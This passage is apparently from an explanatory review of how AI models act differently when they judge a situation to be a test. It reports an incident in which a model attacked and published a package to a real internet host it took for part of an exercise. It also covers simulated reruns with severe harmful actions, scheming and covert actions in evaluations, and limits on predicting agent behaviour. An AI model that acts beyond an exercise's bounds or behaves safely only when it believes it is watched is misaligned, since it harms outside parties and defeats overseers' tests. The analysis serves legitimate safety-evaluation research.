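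Anthropic tested whether that belief explained the attack. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident, one at a time, and they judged 79 percent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment about only 1 percent or so. The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to the upload, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of replays with or without the added evidence. Only a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

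If a belief that the target was simulated had caused the attack, changing the belief should have changed the behaviour. Anthropic's evidence suggests that the model's actions also influenced what it said about its surroundings. Soon after committing to the upload, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88 percent of answers to follow-up questions. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero. A stated belief can't serve as Z in the reweighting formula if it is partly a result of the behaviour.

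Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realised its internet access was real, but it carried on in most replays. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

A model that behaves more safely when it believes a situation is real can still do much of its harm by mistaking real situations for tests. In a hypothetical example, an agent attacks 60 percent of the systems it believes are part of an exercise and 1 percent of those it believes are real. If it mistakes 2 percent of real systems for part of an exercise, it attacks about 2.2 percent of real systems, and more than half of those attacks happen because of the mistake. A test of what the agent does when it knows a system is real would miss the attacks caused by the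 mistake.

Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent. But the newer models did this only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions from these results about real systems.

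### Which safety claims survive

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that developers should limit the safety claims they base on a test once there is evidence that the model behaves differently outside it. They define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like contexts minus its rate in deployment-like contexts on the same tasks. In the example at the start of this section, the differential is −1.6 percentage points.

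An average over test-like and deployment-like contexts can't show how much a model's behaviour differs between them. One model might always show a behaviour in test-like contexts and never in deployment-like ones, while another shows it half the time in both. With equal numbers of each context, both models average 50 percent. A team can avoid this problem by reporting the two averages separately, but building a believable deployment-like version of the test is harder.

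How much the differential matters depends on the claim:

| Claim | Effect of a difference between test and deployment |
|---|---|
| The model can do something | The claim survives, because the test observed it |
| The model does it at a certain rate | The claim is weaker, though the test may still bound the rate |
| The rate is below a safety limit | The claim may be false even though the test result is below the limit |

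In one hypothetical case, a model schemes in 5 percent of tests and the safety limit is 10 percent. If the differential (the test rate minus the deployment rate) is −20 percentage points, the model schemes in 25 percent of deployment cases, which is over the limit. When nobody can estimate the differential, the safety claim is treated as undetermined.

The proposed audit reruns the same tasks in a form closer to deployment, removes suspected cues one at a time to see which ones matter, and publishes the restricted claim beside the original. For the anti-scheming study, the restricted claim is that training reduced covert actions under test conditions. The result with the model's awareness of testing suppressed doesn't give the rate of covert actions in deployment, because real use differs from the test scenarios in many other ways.

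The strongest evidence against applying this argument broadly is Knecht and colleagues' finding that awareness sometimes makes little difference. If the differential is small for most models and behaviours, treating every unaudited claim as undetermined would discard useful results. Vishwarupe and colleagues can answer that a claim still holds if the measured differential is near zero, but someone has to measure it first. They apply their framework only to published incidents and don't measure a differential themselves.

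OpenAI's simulations show that the deployment side of the comparison can be measured for ordinary chat. A scenario that exists only as a test, such as an elaborate plot to tempt a model into sabotage, may have no deployment version for comparison. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this limit. They also warn that a developer who alone decides what counts as deployment-like could choose a version that makes its model look good, and they want independent auditors to be able to contest the choice.

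The case for restricting safety claims applies even when models don't recognise tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by AISI in which sycophancy scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their input as a question. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares tests of harmful output and finds that scores depend on the test's design. It recommends limiting safety claims to properties that evidence suggests the test measures.

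### What behaviour can reveal about new settings

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what a team could establish about an agent's actions in a new setting if it could observe everything the agent does in the original one, with no sampling error. They assume that the agent uses an internal causal model of the world to choose actions that maximise an outcome Y, which the team can observe. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the original setting.

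Even such an agent can be unpredictable, because different causal models can make the same predictions in one setting and different predictions in another. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observations rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if they rule out all but one. Weak predictability could be enough for safety if the dangerous action is the one ruled out.

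Take a yes-or-no outcome, where Y = 1 is what the agent wants, and a new setting that fixes some feature Z at the value z. The old cases where Z already had that value show what each action achieves there. For the remaining cases, the agent may believe anything about what would happen. In the worst case, the advantage that it sees in action a over action a′ is

```
P(z, Y=1 | do(a)) + P(z, Y=0 | do(a′)) − 1
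```

If this is above zero, the agent will not choose a′. If it is zero or below for every alternative to a′, some causal model fits all the observed behaviour without making a′ the worse choice.

In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. The new patients all take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a level that 40 percent of the old patients had. The worst-case advantage is −0.4 for one treatment and −0.8 for the other, so the observations do not rule out either treatment.

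The formula also shows how much overlap is necessary. Neither probability can be larger than the share of old cases where Z equalled z. If the choice of action doesn't affect Z, the expression can be positive only when more than half of the old cases had that value. For example, if z means that a situation contains no test cues, and 10 percent of the tests lacked cues, then without further assumptions, behaviour in the tests couldn't rule out any action in a setting where cues never appear.

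Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows some mechanism has changed but nobody specifies how, no amount of earlier behaviour rules out any action. Data on the new situations can restore some predictability if the agent has the data too. Observing the agent in several settings where different features have been fixed also tightens the bounds on what it might do. This is a reason for a safety team to add tests that differ in the features that will change at release, rather than repeat the same test more often.

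These are worst-case results, and knowing how the environment works, such as which variables have no hidden common cause, can tighten the bounds. Relaxing other assumptions makes prediction harder. For example, if the agent's model is only approximately right, the medical AI's bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88.

The agent may also be pursuing a goal that only resembled Y during training. Bellot and colleagues show that the team can still make some predictions if it can assume how closely the two goals agreed in the original setting. Without that assumption, the agent's behaviour in the original setting places no limit on what it might do in the new one.
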